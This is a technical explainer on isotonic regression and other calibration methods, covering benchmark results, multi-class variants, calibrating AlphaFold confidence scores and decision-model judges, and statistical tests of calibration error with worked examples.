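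If the true rate falls anywhere as the score rises, the coverage guarantee no longer holds. Sometimes this can be detected because the band's lower limit rises above its upper limit at some score, which cannot happen if the band covers a non-decreasing curve. An older band by Yang and Barber doesn't assume that the true rate never falls, but it is always at least as wide. It covers the non-decreasing curve closest to the true one. That curve may differ from the true rate at any given score, and Dimitriadis and colleagues consider its practical meaning unclear.

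## How well does isotonic regression do in experiments?

Isotonic regression usually improves badly calibrated scores a great deal, and about a thousand calibration cases are enough for it to match Platt scaling. In recent benchmarks, however, smooth curves with two or three parameters beat it on the Brier score or log loss, while isotonic regression does best on ECE.

### The rule of 1,000 cases

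The usual advice on sample size comes from Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), *Predicting good probabilities with supervised learning*. They trained ten kinds of classifier, including support vector machines, naive Bayes, neural networks and boosted trees, on eight two-class problems. They then compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling on calibration sets that doubled in size at each step from 32 to 8,192 cases, and measured squared error on separate test cases.

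Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression on small calibration sets. Isotonic regression caught up at between about 200 and 1,000 cases, depending on the classifier, and was always at least as good with 1,000 or more. The paper attributes this to isotonic regression having fewer constraints, which makes it fit more of the noise when data are scarce.

The results also depended on the classifier. Boosted trees and support vector machines rarely produce extreme outputs, a distortion that an S-shaped curve corrects. Naive Bayes has the opposite distortion, which suits isotonic regression better. Neural networks, bagged trees and logistic regression were already well calibrated, so neither method helped them much, and calibrating them on a small set made them worse.

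The scikit-learn guide gives nearly the same advice today. It says isotonic regression should do as well as Platt scaling or better with more than about 1,000 cases, the top of the 2005 range, but can overfit with fewer.

But the rule only concerns where one method's average squared error falls below another's. Individual blocks can still be unreliable, as Nyberg and Klami found when a fit to about 133,000 visitors produced a block of only two. The rule also doesn't account for how rare positives are. If 2% of 1,000 cases are positive, there are only 20 positives. In 2005 Platt scaling was the main competitor, but several newer methods now do better.

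### Large benchmarks on tabular data and images

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, with 1,791 experiments that each pair a trained model with a data set. The main measure is how much a calibration method lowers the Brier score on test cases. *CalArena* reports a win rate for each method, which is the share of competing methods it beats, counting the uncalibrated model as a competitor.

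| Two-class benchmark | Experiments | Win rate of the uncalibrated model | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular data, classical models | 832 | about 0.5 | about 0.6 |
| Tabular data, advanced models | 314 | below 0.5 | above 0.7 |
| Images | 13 | below 0.2 | above 0.8 |

Calibration thus helped the image classifiers consistently, but for the classical tabular models no method reliably improved on doing nothing. The best methods on average were Platt scaling applied to logits and two close relatives of it. *Beta calibration* fits the curve

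1/(1 + exp(−(a log p − b log(1 − p) + c))),

where p is the model's own probability. With a = b = 1 and c = 0 this returns p unchanged, so the method can leave a well-calibrated model alone. *Quadratic scaling* adds the square of the logit to Platt's formula. Spline calibration, which fits a flexible but smooth curve, came fourth.

Isotonic regression did much worse than splines, and also worse than *centred isotonic regression*, a variant that places each block's value at the middle of the block and joins these points with straight lines. In the ten-case example, scores of 0.33 and 0.41 fall in the same block and both get a probability of 1/3. The centred version gives them 0.34 and 0.39. Both methods use the same data and blocks, so the steps themselves make isotonic regression perform worse.

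The ranking changes under ECE, where methods that group scores into bins do well. Berta and colleagues don't count this in favour of those methods, because ECE doesn't measure the information lost when a method gives different cases the same probability.

Platt scaling made the classical tabular models worse when it was applied directly to their probabilities instead of their logits. Isotonic regression gives the same blocks for either input because it uses only the order of the scores. A comparison of the two methods can therefore depend on whether the software passes probabilities or logits to Platt scaling.

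The winning methods do well on real data without a distribution-free bound on the ECE that shrinks to zero. Isotonic regression has such a bound, but these methods cannot, because they give almost every score its own probability.

The benchmark calibrates each model on the same validation cases that were used to choose its settings, which departs from the theorems' assumptions. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), which introduced quadratic scaling, also reuses the validation set, to save data. This is common in practice, but it means that the model's scores on the calibration cases may be slightly too good.

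### Isotonic regression and Venn–Abers on the same data

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 classifiers on two-class tabular problems. They held out each fifth of the data in turn for testing and took the calibration set from the rest. The table shows the average change relative to the same classifier without calibration.

| Method | Log loss | Brier score | Runs in which the Brier score improved |
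|---|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | −4.1% | 54.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | −3.9% | 57.5% |
| Isotonic regression | slightly worse | −3.7% | 52.5% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | improved, but by less than isotonic | not stated |

On the Brier score, isotonic regression does nearly as well as the best methods and better than Platt scaling. On log loss, it is the only one of the four that makes the average worse. Venn–Abers predictors use the same kind of fit, but their merged probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1. The contrast between the first and third rows therefore suggests that most of the damage to log loss comes from the extreme probabilities at the ends, and little from the blocks in between. But Venn–Abers more than doubled the processor time for predictions, while isotonic regression left it almost unchanged.

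The effect of calibration varied widely between classifiers, which the averages don't show. Calibration generally improved the log loss of linear discriminant analysis, a simple classical method, and worsened that of CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees. TabICL, a pretrained model for tabular data that had the best log loss of all 21 classifiers, also seldom benefited. But the calibrated versions were trained on fewer cases, and Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge that they can't separate the harm done by a calibration map from the harm done by the smaller training set.

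Venn–Abers ranks first here, yet in the benchmark by Berta and colleagues it barely improved on uncalibrated tabular models. The two studies use different measures. A win rate counts how often a method beats others, however narrowly, while an average percentage gives more weight to large changes. The 21 classifiers also include weak ones, such as naive Bayes and nearest neighbours, whose scores need much more correction. Isotonic regression and its relatives therefore seem to help most when the original scores are poor, and a user with a strong modern classifier should first check whether it needs calibration.

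### Average error and the error at every value

In *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, Viti and Holler measured the largest error at any issued probability, which neither benchmark does. They studied image segmentation, where a model gives every pixel a probability of belonging to an object. Their nine data sets include skin lesions, polyps, breast and thyroid ultrasound, street scenes, aerial photographs and pets, with between 150 and 739 images each for calibration and testing. They compared histogram binning with six other methods.

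The marginal criterion measures how often the gap for a pixel is within a tolerance. On this criterion, isotonic regression was comparable to beta calibration and Platt scaling on most data sets. Binning did better than most of the other methods, and temperature scaling did badly on several data sets. On the every-value criterion, only binning kept the error below 0.1 with probability above 90%.

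This agrees with the theory and with Gupta and Ramdas's results on credit card data, but the size of the advantage is uncertain for two reasons. First, the probability comes from five random splits of the images, so "above 90%" means that binning succeeded in all five. Second, the formula compares each output probability with the observed rate in its whole bin. Suppose a bin runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and a perfectly calibrated map outputs every value in that range equally often. The observed rate is 0.5, so the formula gives an error of 0.3 at both ends. Histogram binning avoids this penalty because it outputs only one value per bin.

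Binning also lowered the Dice score, which measures how well the predicted object overlaps the true one. The score fell by 9.1% on the polyp images with ten bins and by 14.2% on the thyroid images with 30 bins. Isotonic regression never lowered it by more than 0.8%. A wide bin receives a single probability, so all its pixels fall on the same side of the 50% threshold.

Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so their labels are not independent. A calibration set of 50 images with 256 × 256 pixels has 3.3 million labels, but they contain far less information than 3.3 million independent ones. Viti and Holler derive a bound that accounts for this dependence. It uses a number R for each pixel, the total influence of that pixel's label on itself and on the pixels that come later in a fixed order. Independent pixels have R = 1. If every pixel has R = 10, the main term of the bound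 is the same as for a hundredth as many independent pixels.

R is not known in advance, so Viti and Holler estimate it. They train a small neural network to predict each pixel's label from earlier ones, change one label, and record how much the predictions for other pixels change at different distances. Because the resulting curve is an estimate, the bound is too, so it is not a guarantee in the sense of the theorems for independent cases. The observed errors of binning were consistent with the bound. The proof also assumes that, once a pixel's bin is known, the bins of other pixels add no information about its label, which Viti and Holler concede may be too strong an assumption in some settings.

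### More than two classes

The standard extension of isotonic regression to more than two classes fits one map per class, treating that class as positive and all others as negative. The resulting probabilities for a case rarely add up to 1, so the method divides each by their sum.

This rescaling can undo the calibration. Suppose 60% of the pictures to which the cat map gives 0.6 show cats, so the map is calibrated there. For half of these pictures, the dog and bird maps give 0.3 and 0.1, so the three values sum to 1 and rescaling changes nothing. For the other half, the dog and bird maps give 0.5 and 0.4, so the sum is 1.5 and rescaling lowers the cat probability to 0.4. If 60% of that half also show cats, 0.4 is too low.

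The dog map can still be calibrated on its own, because it only has to be right on average over all pictures with the same dog score. On the calibration set, the sums average exactly 1, since each map's probabilities add up to the number of cases in its class, but the sum for an individual picture can still differ from 1. Rescaling can also change the order within a class, so a picture with a higher cat score may get a lower cat probability.

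The second problem is a shortage of data. In *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, Arad and Rosset (2025) calibrated ImageNet classifiers with 12,500 images and 1,000 classes, which leaves each class's map an average of 12.5 positive examples. Their experiments covered 75 models on seven image and text data sets. On five of the seven, fitting one map per class ranked below no calibration on log loss.

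Two proposed replacements pool the classes, on the assumption that a model is overconfident in much the same way about each one.

- *NA-FIR* fits a single non-decreasing map to the scores of all classes together, and chooses its values to minimize the log loss after rescaling. Changing one block's value now affects the probabilities of the other classes too, so PAV no longer finds the best solution. The method starts from the PAV blocks and improves their values by random search.
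- *SCIR* sorts each case's classes from most to least likely and estimates the chance that the true class is among the top one, the top two and so on. These chances must not decrease as the model's cumulative probability or the number of classes rises. Subtracting each from the next gives probabilities that add up to 1 without rescaling.

The results below are for one network, a DenseNet-121 trained to distinguish 100 kinds of image. The ECE covers only the class to which the network assigns the highest probability.

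| Method | Log loss | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 2.056 | 0.210 | 75.5% |
| Isotonic, one map per class | 1.718 | 0.080 | 75.3% |
| Isotonic, one pooled map, rescaled afterwards | 1.194 | 0.076 | 75.5% |
| NA-FIR | 1.112 | 0.049 | 75.5% |
| SCIR | 1.204 | 0.016 | 75.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.190 | 0.051 | 75.5% |

Pooling the classes produces most of the improvement in log loss, and allowing for the rescaling adds a smaller gain. Plain temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, does about as well as the pooled isotonic map.

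NA-FIR had the best average rank across models on log loss for five of the seven data sets. Temperature scaling ranked best on food photographs. Matrix scaling, a parametric method, ranked best on Yelp reviews, which had 12,500 calibration cases for only five classes. On the same reviews, fitting one isotonic map per class gave a better Brier score than either new variant, so this older method is reasonable when there are few classes and plenty of data. The new variants are also slow. On ImageNet, NA-FIR took about 15 minutes and SCIR about two hours, while temperature scaling took seconds.

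The benchmark by Berta and colleagues doesn't include these two variants, but its results suggest the same conclusion. One-map-per-class methods that group scores into bins did worse than no calibration on classical tabular models, while the centred isotonic variant was among the better methods. Structured matrix scaling, which adjusts all classes jointly, performed best overall. It did worse than splines, the best one-map-per-class method, on problems with three classes, but its advantage grew with the number of classes.

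### AlphaFold scores: a use of isotonic regression

Biologists use AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, to model how proteins bind to each other. They often use a confidence score called ipTM to choose which models to study further. The score lies between 0 and 1, but it was not designed to be the probability that a model is right.

Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, used isotonic regression to turn ipTM into the probability that a model's DockQ, a measure of agreement with the experimentally determined structure, reaches a given threshold. The standard thresholds are 0.23 for acceptable quality, 0.49 for medium and 0.80 for high, and each has its own isotonic map. For antibodies bound to their targets, they fitted the maps to 269,105 models of 7,045 complexes and tested them on 62,681 models of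 1,257 later complexes.

| Quality required | ECE, raw ipTM | ECE, isotonic | Brier, raw ipTM | Brier, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.146 | 0.028 | 0.121 | 0.093 |
| Medium | 0.191 | 0.014 | 0.133 | 0.082 |
| High | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.203 | 0.072 |

A single score could not have been the correct probability of passing for each of the three thresholds, because the same models pass the lowest threshold far more often than the highest. A laboratory can add up the calibrated probabilities for its selected models to estimate how many will pass. Calibration changed the AUROC by at most 0.001.

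Fifty labelled models were enough for isotonic regression to improve on raw ipTM at every threshold, and the gains levelled off at 500 to 1,000. This doesn't refute the rule of 1,000 cases, because that rule is about when isotonic regression catches up with Platt scaling, and Sagadinov and colleagues didn't fit Platt scaling or beta calibration to the same thresholds. They compared isotonic regression with the raw score, which is easy to beat when its ECE is 0.334. They also put the effective sample size of the full set closer to the number of complexes than to the number of models, because models of the same complex resemble each other.

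### Decision models and language-model judges: other methods

Developers increasingly use one AI system to judge another's output. Some ask a language model for a verdict. Since September 2026, developers have also been able to use *decision models*, which take a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each without writing any text. TypeSafe's Jev was the first, and Husain and Saha (2026) list others from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*. They note that people often apply the default threshold of 0.5 to these probabilities without checking whether it suits the task.

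TypeSafe promises calibrated probabilities. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, tested this by asking models whether a passage answers a search query and comparing the probabilities with human judgements. Only 66% of the query-passage pairs to which Jev gave a probability above 0.9 were relevant. FLAN-UL2, a language model used as a judge, was about as overconfident, at 64%.

They corrected this with Platt scaling, not isotonic regression. They fitted its two parameters to 2,257 query–passage pairs from 2019 and applied the map to 2,786 pairs from 2021, which came from a new collection of documents. Jev's ECE fell from 0.211 to 0.100, its Brier score from 0.213 to 0.147 and its log loss from 1.315 to 0.478. More than half of the original log loss came from 158 pairs that Jev had wrongly scored as exactly 0 or 1.

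The remaining ECE of 0.100 is large. If it remains because the true curve isn't S-shaped, isotonic regression could reduce it further, and 2,257 pairs would satisfy the rule of thumb. But the pairs come from only 43 queries, so they aren't independent. And if the error comes from a difference between the two years, no map fitted to the 2019 data can remove it. Zhuang and colleagues didn't try isotonic regression, so their results don't show whether it would help.

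Other studies of decision models also report miscalibration, and they don't use isotonic regression either. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), from the developers of a competing model, reports calibration errors of 0.089 for Perplexity's Decider, 0.138 for Jev and 0.193 for Cloudflare's Clef, all due to overconfidence. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) used temperature scaling, which left errors of 0.031 to 0.105 on social-science tasks. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), excluding answers with a probability below 0.1 raised the ECE on yes/no questions from 0.03–0.09 to 0.08–0.18. Many easy negatives can thus make a model look better calibrated than it is on difficult decisions.

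### When the new cases come from elsewhere

The isotonic maps for AlphaFold and the Platt map for Jev both became unreliable on data from another source. Sagadinov and colleagues fitted a map to a general set of protein complexes and applied it to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold database. Zhuang and colleagues applied their 2019 map to four collections from other domains, where they also used a looser definition of relevance.

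| Map and new data | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic, AlphaFold database, acceptable quality | 0.102 | 0.116 | 0.142 | 0.156 |
| Isotonic, AlphaFold database, medium quality | 0.092 | 0.163 | 0.146 | 0.187 |
| Isotonic, AlphaFold database, high quality | 0.309 | 0.081 | 0.212 | 0.112 |
| Platt, Jev, average of four new collections | 0.175 | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.214 |

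The old map helped only where the raw score was very poor. A new map fitted to a few labelled cases from the new source helped at all three thresholds. At the high-quality threshold, five complexes from the AlphaFold database were enough for the new map to clearly beat the raw score. At the two lower thresholds, where raw ipTM was fairly well calibrated, it took about 30 complexes to improve the ECE, and the Brier score improved more slowly.

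## How can one check an isotonic fit before relying on it?

The most direct check is to test the fit on labelled cases that were not used to train the classifier or fit the map. Because the blocks were chosen without these cases, ordinary binomial calculations are valid for the test cases, but not for the calibration cases.

An improvement on the calibration set is not enough to validate an isotonic fit, because the fit can never have a larger squared error there than the raw scores, as *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* notes.

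### Estimating the error block by block

A step-function fit issues only a few distinct probabilities, so a tester can compare each one with the share of positives in its block. Suppose a fit to 1,000 calibration cases has five blocks after merging, and 500 test cases give these results:

| Probability issued | Test cases | Positives expected | Positives observed | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
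| 0.04 | 200 | 8 | 11 | +3 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 120 | 24 | 21 | −3 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 90 | 40.5 | 46 | +5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 42 | 39 | −3 | 2.5 |
| 0.93 | 30 | 27.9 | 25 | −2.9 | −0.4 |

The absolute differences add up to 17.4, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated ECE of 0.035. This *plug-in* estimate uses the observed shares in place of the true rates.

The plug-in estimate of ECE is too high on average, because it counts chance deviations in either direction as error. In a calibrated block with a true rate of 0.5 and 25 test cases, the observed share differs from 0.5 by 0.08 on average. With 100 cases the average gap is 0.04, and with 400 it is 0.02. If all five probabilities in the table were right, the estimate would still average 0.027, so the observed 0.035 is only weak evidence of miscalibration.

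The upward bias is convenient for anyone who wants an upper limit. Replacing one of N test cases changes the estimate by at most 2/N. By McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any quantity that depends only slightly on each case, the estimate then falls more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/N) below its own average with probability at most δ. That average is at least the true ECE, so

ECE ≤ estimate + √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

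with probability at least 1 − δ. For the 500 test cases and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.035 + 0.096 = 0.13. The bound proved in advance for five blocks and 1,000 calibration cases is 1.7.

One can remove the bias from the average squared gap. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, analyse a correction from meteorology that subtracts s(1 − s)/(m − 1) from each block's squared gap, where s is the observed share in the block and m is its number of test cases. On average, this equals the amount chance adds. In the example, the correction reduces the root-mean-square gap from 0.042 to 0.011, so most of the apparent error is noise.

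Kumar and colleagues prove that, with B distinct probabilities, the number of test cases needed is proportional to √B for the corrected estimate and to B for the plug-in estimate. Their theorem assumes that no probability is much rarer than the others. An isotonic fit with blocks of two or three cases violates this assumption, and the correction also needs at least two test cases in every block.

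No such correction exists for the ECE. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that an unbiased estimate is impossible even in the simplest setting. The expected value of any estimate from m yes-or-no labels is a polynomial in the true rate. The squared gap is also such a polynomial, but the absolute gap is not, because it has a corner where the gap is zero.

They propose an estimate that is too low on average instead. It uses some of the test cases to guess, for each issued probability p, whether the true rate is higher or lower. On the remaining cases it averages Y − p where the guess was "higher" and p − Y where it was "lower". If every guess is right, the estimate equals the true ECE on average, and wrong guesses reduce it. In a perfectly calibrated block it averages zero whatever the guesses are, not 0.08. For a step function, the true ECE therefore lies between the averages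 of the two estimates, though either estimate can fall on the wrong side of it on a particular test set.

### Maps with continuous outputs

Binning can instead underestimate the calibration error when a map outputs a continuous range of probabilities, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true error. They also show that, for any choice of bins, some distribution has a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. On ImageNet, a Platt-scaled classifier appeared to have a root-mean-square calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that.

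Kumar and colleagues say that binning can't measure the calibration error of isotonic regression or Platt scaling. For isotonic regression, this is true of scikit-learn's version, which interpolates between blocks, but not of the step function. Someone who wants a verifiable ECE should therefore output the block values without interpolation.

For other maps, an upper limit on the ECE requires an assumption about how the true rate varies with the issued probability. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) derive finite-sample limits in two ways, both of which need independent cases not used to train the classifier. One part of the data is used to estimate the curve of true rates, and the other to measure how far the issued probabilities lie from it. The limit includes allowances for the errors in both steps.

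Their first method assumes that the curve's total variation is at most a known number. If the true rate never falls as the issued probability rises, that number is 1. The second method makes no assumption about the original classifier but changes its output. It replaces each probability s with a random value t near it, drawn from 0 to 1 with density proportional to

1 / (e^((s − t)/h) + e^(−(s − t)/h)),

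where h sets the size of the change. Each new value mixes cases with slightly different original probabilities, which smooths the curve. Its slope can't exceed 1/(2h), and its second derivative can't exceed 3/(2h²). With h = 1/64, the slope is at most 32, and the AUROC hardly changed on film reviews, spam or images.

Ciosek and colleagues advise using the random perturbation where possible and otherwise assuming bounded variation. Without either, they consider the problem intractable in practice. Even with the perturbation, they need about ten million cases to bring the limit within 0.01 to 0.02 of the true error. Ordinary binning did very well on three of their four synthetic examples, but on the fourth its error stayed large however much data they added.

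The step function avoids all this because it has few values to check. Perturbing it would also have a practical drawback, since the same patient could receive a different probability each time the program ran.

### Testing the Cutoff Calibration Error

The Cutoff Calibration Error can be estimated for any map, with or without interpolation. Rossellini and colleagues' plug-in estimate is the largest net difference over any interval of issued probabilities, divided by N. One computes it by sorting the test cases by issued probability and keeping a running total of the differences between labels and probabilities, starting at 0. The largest net difference is the highest value of the total minus the lowest. In the table this is 5.5 − (−0.4) = 5.9, so the estimate is 5.9/500 = 0.012.

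They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √N

of the true value. For δ = 0.1 this is 22.1/√N, or 0.99 for 500 test cases and 0.70 for 1,000. It takes about 49,000 cases to bring the margin down to 0.1. With this margin, the fallback to the base rate that Rossellini and colleagues proposed for Platt scaling works for any model, provided that the cases used to estimate the error weren't used to train it.

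The margin can be much smaller for someone who needs only an upper limit. The 20 allows for the way the estimate searches for the worst interval, which tends to make it too high. An estimate that is too high does no harm to an upper limit, so the argument used for the ECE works here as well:

Cutoff Calibration Error ≤ estimate + √(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

At δ = 0.1 the margin is now 2.1/√N, which is 0.096 for 500 test cases and 0.021 for 10,000. In the example, the Cutoff Calibration Error is at most 0.11 with 90% confidence, so moving a decision threshold could reduce the average loss per case by at most 0.11. Because the highest block contains only 6% of the test cases, all its probabilities could be badly wrong without pushing the overall error above 0.11.

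### An alarm at 0.9

If a program raises an alarm whenever the probability is above 0.9, only scores in the highest block of the example trigger it. The fit assigns that block a probability of 0.93, and 25 of its 30 test cases are positive, a share of 0.83.

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.65 to 0.94. If the true rate were 0.65, the chance of seeing 25 or more positives would be 2.5%, and if it were 0.94, the chance of seeing 25 or fewer would be 2.5%. The gap between the two Venn–Abers probabilities is not a confidence interval for the true rate.

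The interval contains 0.93, so the test doesn't refute the issued probability, but it doesn't confirm that nine alarms in ten are right either. Using a one-sided limit, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of correct alarms is at least 0.68.

Whether that justifies the alarm depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. A threshold of 0.9 is appropriate when a false alarm is nine times as bad. If each miss counts as one unit of harm, the five false alarms among the 30 test cases add up to 45 units, while raising no alarm would have missed 25 positives, for 25 units. At the observed share the alarm does more harm than good, although the interval includes true rates above 0.9. Until there are more data, a cautious user would review these cases rather than act on them automatically.

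If the true rate is 0.93, the block needs about 400 test cases before the interval typically excludes 0.9. Since 6% of cases fall in the block, a random test set would need about 6,700 labels. Labeling only the cases that raise the alarm requires far fewer, and it is valid because the tester selects them by score, without looking at the labels.

The 95% confidence level applies to one block chosen in advance. A tester who checks all five blocks, or picks the one that looks worst, needs a 99% interval for each to keep the overall confidence at 95%. For the alarm block, that interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. The simultaneous formula that Gupta and colleagues proved for fixed bins also applies to test data, but it is designed for larger bins and gives a tolerance of 0.80 with 30 cases.

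### Reused data

The theorems assume that the calibration cases had no influence on the classifier. Developers often break this assumption, and Gupta and colleagues observe that many calibrate on the validation set. Reusing the training set is worse, because if the classifier has memorized its training labels, the isotonic fit may output only zeros and ones.

A fresh test set can reveal this damage, because the test intervals hold however the map was built. But the test set stops being fresh once its results influence the map. If a developer tries 20 maps and keeps the one with the lowest estimated error, the upper limit has to hold for all 20 at once, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(20/δ). With 1,000 test cases and δ = 0.1, this raises the margin from 0.068 to 0.103. The correction works only if the developer fixed the 20 maps before seeing the test labels. A developer who keeps adjusting the map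 in response to test results needs new test cases.

### Cases that are not independent

If labels from the same source tend to agree, an ordinary test interval is too narrow. Suppose the 30 alarms come from six users with five alarms each, and the correlation between two labels from the same user is 0.5. The variance of the observed share is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as for independent cases, so the 30 cases provide about as much information as ten independent ones. With 8 positives out of 10, which is a similar share, the exact interval runs from 0.44 to 0.97.

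In *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, Viti and Holler split their data by image, so no image has pixels in both the calibration set and the test set.

The same rule applies to users and documents. If one user's cases are in both sets, the test measures performance on familiar users, which may be better than performance on new ones. A tester can get an interval that allows for dependence among a user's cases by repeatedly resampling whole users and recomputing the share each time. With only six users, though, even that interval is unreliable, and the tester needs data from more people.

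### A different population

A test set can show calibration only for the population it comes from. Molas (2026) makes this point about the decision model Jev in the blog post *Jev can't be calibrated*. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive different mail. Jev gives both the same probability for the same message, so it may be calibrated for one company but not the other. Molas recommends treating Jev's outputs as scores and recalibrating them on a few hundred of the user's own labelled examples.

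The title is an overstatement. A model that returned each message's true probability of being spam would be calibrated at both companies if that probability were the same at both. But an isotonic block combines different kinds of cases, and its value depends on the mix. Suppose half of the patients in a block are young, with a 30% risk, and half are old, with a 70% risk. The block's value of 0.5 is then correct. At a hospital where 80% of the patients in the block are old, the true rate is 0.62, although the risk for each age group is the same.

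This is called *covariate shift*: the mix of cases changes, but the chance of a positive for each kind of case does not. Gupta and colleagues correct for it by weighting each labelled case from the old population by w(x), which is how common cases like x are in the new population relative to the old one. The corrected value for a bin is

sum of w(x) × label / sum of w(x).

In the example, old patients get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and young patients 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which gives (1.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3)/2 = 0.62.

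If the weights are known and lie between L and U, then with probability at least 1 − α the corrected values for all B bins are within

c · (U/L)² · √( B ln(6B/α) / (2n) )

of the true rates in the new population, once n is large enough. Here c is a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The factor (U/L)² can be expensive. In the hospital example U/L is 4, so the tolerance is 16 times as large as with equal weights, and cancelling this out would take 256 times as many cases. The proof also assumes bins with roughly equal numbers of cases, which isotonic blocks don't have. If the weights are themselves estimates, Gupta and colleagues prove only that the error vanishes as the data grow, provided that the estimated weights approach the true ones.

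Reweighting can't help when the new population includes kinds of cases that never occurred in the old one, or when the risk for the same kind of case has changed. A new base rate is a common example of the second problem. If the scores of positives and of negatives are distributed as before, the odds in every block change by the same factor. Suppose the alarm block's 0.93 was correct when 28% of cases were positive. If only 10% are positive now, the odds fall from 13.3 to 3.8, and the true rate in the block is 0.79, but the program would still issue 0.93 and raise the alarm.

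Some of these changes are visible without labels. If 6% of the test cases fell in the highest block and 15% of this month's cases do, the population has changed and the old interval no longer applies. But the true rates can also change while the share of cases in each block stays the same, which one can detect only with new labels.

### What to report with a calibrated probability

A probability of 0.93 means little to a reader who can't tell whether it rests on two cases or two thousand. Four facts should accompany it, shown here for the alarm:

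- **Calibration cases (n):** 1,000, along with the number of separate users, documents or images if that is smaller.
- **Blocks in the fit:** 5, after merging.
- **Size of the block used:** 57 calibration cases, 53 of them positive.
- **Test interval:** 0.65 to 0.94 at 95% confidence, from 25 positives among 30 fresh cases, with the date and source of those cases.
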